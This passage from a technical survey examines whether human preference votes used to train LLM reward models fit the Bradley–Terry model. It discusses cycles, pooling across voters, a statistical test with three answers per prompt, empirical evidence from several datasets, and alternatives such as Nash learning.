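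Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate these two sources of error by splitting the excess loss into an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The excess loss is how much worse a reward model predicts votes than someone who knows the true win probabilities. The embedding loss arises when the embedding merges answers that people distinguish. The agreement cost arises when no scores fit the win probabilities that remain after merging.

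Their example has three answers in a cycle, each preferred to the next with probability 2/3. If the embedding merges answers 1 and 3, every win probability conditional on the embeddings is 1/2. Equal scores then fit perfectly, so a test of fit on these embeddings cannot detect the cycle, and the whole excess loss of 0.057 per vote is embedding loss. If the embedding separates all three answers, the cycle is detectable. Equal scores are still the best fit, but the same 0.057 is now agreement cost.

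Dong and colleagues conclude that richer embeddings can make a reward model worse. In their experiments on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total excess loss was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. Cycles alone cannot explain why the loss was higher for larger embeddings. A finer embedding that keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one also allows every reward that the coarser one allows, so the best achievable loss cannot rise, and the increase probably comes from the fitting.

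Sun and colleagues propose asking people to compare answers to different prompts. They expect quality to differ more between prompts than within one, which would make the better answer easier to recognise. Such comparisons would also join the separate edges into a graph with cycles, which would make the model testable. But the test would check a stronger assumption, that answers to different prompts, such as a recipe and a proof, can be placed on one scale of quality.

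### Accuracy, calibration and fit

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of new votes in which the higher-scored answer won. Calibration is a stricter criterion. It requires that, among pairs with a predicted win probability of 70%, the favoured answer wins 70% of the time. Goodness of fit depends on whether any set of scores could give the right probability for every individual pair. The table shows how the three criteria can give different results.

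| True win probabilities | Predictions | Accuracy (best possible) | Calibrated? | Could other scores fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every favourite, separate prompts | 0.9 | 70% (70%) | no | yes |
| 0.6 for half the favourites, 0.8 for the rest, separate prompts | 0.7 | 70% (70%) | yes | yes |
| Cycle of three answers, each beating the next with 2/3 | 0.5 | 50% (67%) | yes | no |

In the last row, the predictions are perfectly calibrated because each answer wins half of its votes, yet no scores can represent the cycle. Low accuracy does not prove misfit either, because even a perfect model reaches only 60% accuracy if people split 60–40 on every pair.

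When each pair has only one vote, the case in the second row produces the same kind of data as a true probability of 0.7 for every pair, unless something in the text separates the two groups of pairs. The held-out check against raw win shares in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* therefore needs repeated votes on each pair.

### Pooling people can break the model

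Votes usually come from many people, and the pooled votes may not follow Bradley–Terry even if each person's votes follow it exactly. Suppose two equally large groups compare three answers, A, B and C. Everyone scores A at 2 and C at 0, but the first group scores B at 0 and the second scores it at 2.

| | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one, log-odds | 2 | 0 | 2 |
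| Group two, log-odds | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Group one, probability | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Group two, probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Both groups pooled | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

From the first two pooled probabilities, Bradley–Terry predicts 0.83 for A against C, which is too low. The model fails because pooling averages probabilities, not log-odds. For A against B, the log-odds average 1, but the pooled probability of 0.69 corresponds to log-odds of only 0.80. The groups agree about A against C, so pooling leaves those log-odds at 2. The log-odds around the loop sum to 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 = −0.40.

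Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) still holds because 0.88 exceeds 0.69. Bradley–Terry scores also put the answers in the right order. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit gives 0.71, 0.71 and 0.86, each off by about two percentage points.

Disagreement can also create a cycle in the majority preferences, as in Shah and colleagues' example of pooled voters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three people are enough to produce one. If each person chose one of the six rankings of three answers at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle 5.6% of the time with three people and 8.8% of the time in a very large group. Real people agree more than this, so cycles should be rarer.

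Data pooled across people can still fit Bradley–Terry. Sun and colleagues derive the model by treating the Gumbel noise in each answer's score as a bias that varies from person to person. Their derivation requires the biases to share one distribution. In the example above they do not, because people disagree more about B than about A or C.

### A test with three answers per prompt

Testing the assumption within prompts requires loops within prompts. The simplest design has three answers per prompt and k votes on each of the three pairs. Each vote should come from a different, randomly chosen person, so that the votes are independent. For each prompt, the analyst sums the observed log-odds around the loop to get Ĉ, an estimate of the true sum C. Under Bradley–Terry, C is zero for every prompt.

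C may be positive for some prompts and negative for others, so a simple average could hide the misfit. The test therefore pools the squares:

T = Σ (Ĉ² − V),

where the sum runs over prompts and V is the variance of Ĉ due to chance, about the total of 1/(k p(1 − p)) over the three pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, T averages roughly zero.

The squared sum also measures how much the misfit raises the loss. If the three pairs are about equally lopsided, the best Bradley–Terry fit spreads the error evenly, with C/3 on each pair, and the average loss per vote rises by about p(1 − p)C²/18. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for the agreement cost, with p(1 − p) taken from the most lopsided pair.

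Suppose C is 0.5 or −0.5 for every prompt, which means an error of about four percentage points per pair when the answers are nearly even. With ten votes per pair, V is 3 × 4/10 = 1.2. The standard error of Ĉ is therefore 1.1, more than twice the true sum, so a single prompt reveals almost nothing. The quantity Ĉ² − V averages 0.25 and has a standard deviation of about 1.7. For 80% power at the 5% level, its average over m prompts must lie about 2.49 standard errors above zero:

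0.25 = 2.49 × 1.7/√m.

This gives m ≈ 285. The misfit makes Ĉ² slightly more variable, so the test needs roughly 300 prompts and 9,000 votes, about 6% of the 160,000 comparisons in the collection mentioned at the start.

Smaller departures take far more votes to detect, and halving C multiplies the required number by about 16. If every prompt looked like the example with two groups, where C is −0.40 and one pair is lopsided, the test would need about 1,900 prompts and 57,000 votes. With five votes per pair instead of ten, it would need about four times as many prompts and twice as many votes. Concentrating votes on fewer prompts reduces the total number of votes needed, but the result then covers a less varied set of prompts.

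Predicting the direction of the loop would greatly reduce the data needed. If the answers always came from the same three language models and C had the same sign on every prompt, the analyst could average Ĉ without squaring it, and about 30 prompts and 900 votes would be enough.

The log-odds are infinite if one answer wins all ten votes, so a practical test needs a different estimate. One option is to group the votes on a prompt into rounds, each with one vote per pair. A round scores 1 if the results form a cycle in one direction, −1 if they form the reverse cycle, and 0 otherwise. Under Bradley–Terry the average score is zero, because the two cycles are equally likely. The product of the scores of two rounds is an unbiased estimate of the square of the average score, and the test can pool these products over prompts. The test requires at least two votes per pair.

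With a single vote per pair, the share of prompts with a cycle is hard to interpret. Under either Bradley–Terry or moderate stochastic transitivity, independent votes form a cycle at most 25% of the time, so a higher share would be evidence against both, but a lower share is compatible with either. When the true preferences form a cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability 2/3, the votes form a cycle 33% of the time.

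### Evidence from human preference data

Related chatbots on Arena get more one-sided votes than their scores imply. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this need not be true of reward models, because giving each answer its own score could remove a misfit that comes from averaging over prompts. They therefore looked for a similar effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, about eight for each of 21,462 texts. Nearly all the texts were Reddit posts.

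In their model, each summary has its own quality, estimated from all of its comparisons, and the multipliers apply to differences in quality. The multiplier for two summaries from the same language model was 1.17 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24), relative to comparisons between a human summary and a model's summary. Bakshi and colleagues had fixed the statistical model and the main outcome before analysing the votes.

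Several checks count against this result. The multiplier was 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08) in the training split alone and 1.08 (0.93 to 1.18) in the validation splits. The pooled estimate is higher than both, which suggests that some other difference between the splits inflated it. A more precise simulation raised the multiplier for summaries from unrelated models from 1.04 to 1.15, almost the same as the 1.16 for summaries from the same model. The multiplier also fell as summaries became more similar in meaning, whereas on Arena it rose. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

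They also analysed MultiPref, in which crowdworkers and experts judged answers from six language models. Its designers compared every pair of models about 500 times, so the results do not depend on which pairs a website chose to show. The multiplier was 1.47 for two sizes of one model, though the interval ran from 0.83 to 2.37. It was 1.11 (0.93 to 1.31) for models from the same lab. These multipliers were 1.81 and 1.36 for crowdworkers alone, and 1.14 and 0.88 for experts alone. Each kind of relationship is represented by only one or two pairs of models. The scores also describe models, not individual answers, so these estimates do not test a reward model directly.

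PRISM ratings of answers from two versions of one model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. In Thurstone's model, these correlations would imply a multiplier of 1.31. The multiplier estimated from the choices was 1.30, but its interval ran from 0.77 to 2.10. Cycles within a person's judgments cannot appear in these ratings, because people rated answers on a slider and numbers always have a consistent order.

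This problem is common. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million preferences on 300,000 questions, or about four per question. But one of its main sources derives preferences from the scores of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and such preferences cannot form a cycle, even when a question has several of them.

Published cycle rates mostly describe language models acting as judges. Jahan and colleagues report that such judges violate transitivity in 4.7% to 15.3% of cases. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also measures intransitivity with Llama 3 models as evaluators. Rates below 25% are compatible with Bradley–Terry if a judge's verdicts vary at random, but if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same comparison, even one cycle means that its verdicts cannot come from a single score per answer. These rates do not show how often people's preferences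 form cycles, and few studies have measured that directly.

Misfit may also depend on how people are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied choices between short sequences of moves by a simulated vehicle. They trained people to follow a particular preference model, showed them the quantities it uses, or changed only the wording of the question. Each method brought choices closer to at least one tested model. A rejection of Bradley–Terry could therefore reflect the voting interface as well as people's preferences.

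### What pairs cannot reveal about larger choices

Reward models are often used to pick the best of many answers, but the pairwise probabilities, even if known exactly, do not determine how people choose from larger sets. Suppose three answers have the same average appeal, so every pair splits 50–50 and Bradley–Terry fits exactly. If people's opinions of the three are unrelated, a third of them like each answer best. If answers 1 and 2 are instead near-copies, opinions of them might have a correlation of 0.8. In a model with normally distributed opinions, every pair would still split 50–50, but 43% of people would like answer 3 best and 29% would like each of the others best.

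Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that for any such normal model with at least three items, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give the same pairwise probabilities. More votes on pairs cannot remove this ambiguity, but asking people for the best of three answers does, apart from an overall shift and scale.

In one simulation, all items had the same average appeal but opinions of them were strongly correlated. After seeing how a person ranked four items, a model trained on choices from three items predicted the person's preference between two others correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on pairs. The benefit on real data was small. For ratings of films and jokes, training on choices from three items gave no higher accuracy than Bradley–Terry, and in one sushi data set accuracy was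 68% instead of 66%.

### General preference models or order alone

A general preference model, like Lee and Chen's model for StarCraft and tennis, has no scores and can represent cycles. It takes two answers as input and predicts the log-odds U(i, j) that people prefer i to j. Without scores, developers need another definition of the best behaviour. Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time.

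Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 0.9, answer 2 to answer 3 with probability 0.6, and answer 3 to answer 1 with probability 0.6. Bradley–Terry gives answer 1 the highest score because it wins 65% of its votes on average. A language model trained only to maximise this score would always give answer 1, although most people prefer answer 3 to it. The Nash solution gives answers 1 and 2 with probability 1/6 each and answer 3 with probability 2/3. This mixture wins half its votes against each answer.

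There is little evidence so far that real votes require a model that allows cycles. Work on such models often relies on artificial cycles. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes three answers from the UltraFeedback data set and switches the criterion from pair to pair, so that A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. It also adds a fourth answer that beats the other three. Scores can predict at most five of the resulting six pairs correctly, while models that allow cycles learn all six. This shows that the models can represent such cycles, but not how often people switch criteria in this way. Bakshi and colleagues tried a model with intransitive preferences on Arena votes, and it brought almost no improvement.

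The choice of method also matters less when cycles are weak. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure how far U is from the nearest sum of two terms, one for each answer. If this distance is small, Nash learning stays close to ordinary training with a reward equal to each answer's average log-odds of beating the starting model's answers.

Sun and colleagues defend reward models on different grounds, arguing that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best answer. If so, the exact probabilities, and therefore the fit of Bradley–Terry, would matter little. They propose a simpler alternative, which is to train a classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language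 Model Post-Training* (2025) adds that such classifiers can outperform Bradley–Terry when the votes are noisy.

The argument is strongest when SST holds and every pair of answers gets the same number of votes. The better of two answers then does at least as well as the other against every opponent, so Bradley–Terry scores cannot reverse their order. This explains why the order is right in the example with two groups, even though the probabilities are wrong.

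Without SST, Bradley–Terry can rank answers in the wrong order even if most votes in every pair go to the better answer. Xing constructs such a case from the model of limited attention. For instance, if A is better than B and B is better than C, A might win 52.5% of votes against B and 52.5% against C, while B wins 62.2% against C. B then wins 54.9% of its votes on average and A only 52.5%, so Bradley–Terry ranks B above A. A classifier that predicts how often each answer wins would make the same mistake. If the majorities form a cycle, there is no correct order to recover.

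The order of the scores is also not enough for the usual form of training, which rewards high scores but penalises moving away from the starting model. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, the best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β), so the sizes of the score gaps matter. Suppose the starting model gives three answers equal probability, β is 1, and the scores are 0, 1 and 2. The best policy then gives the highest-scoring answer a probability of 67%. Changing the scores to 0, 1 and 4 keeps the order but raises this probability to 94%.
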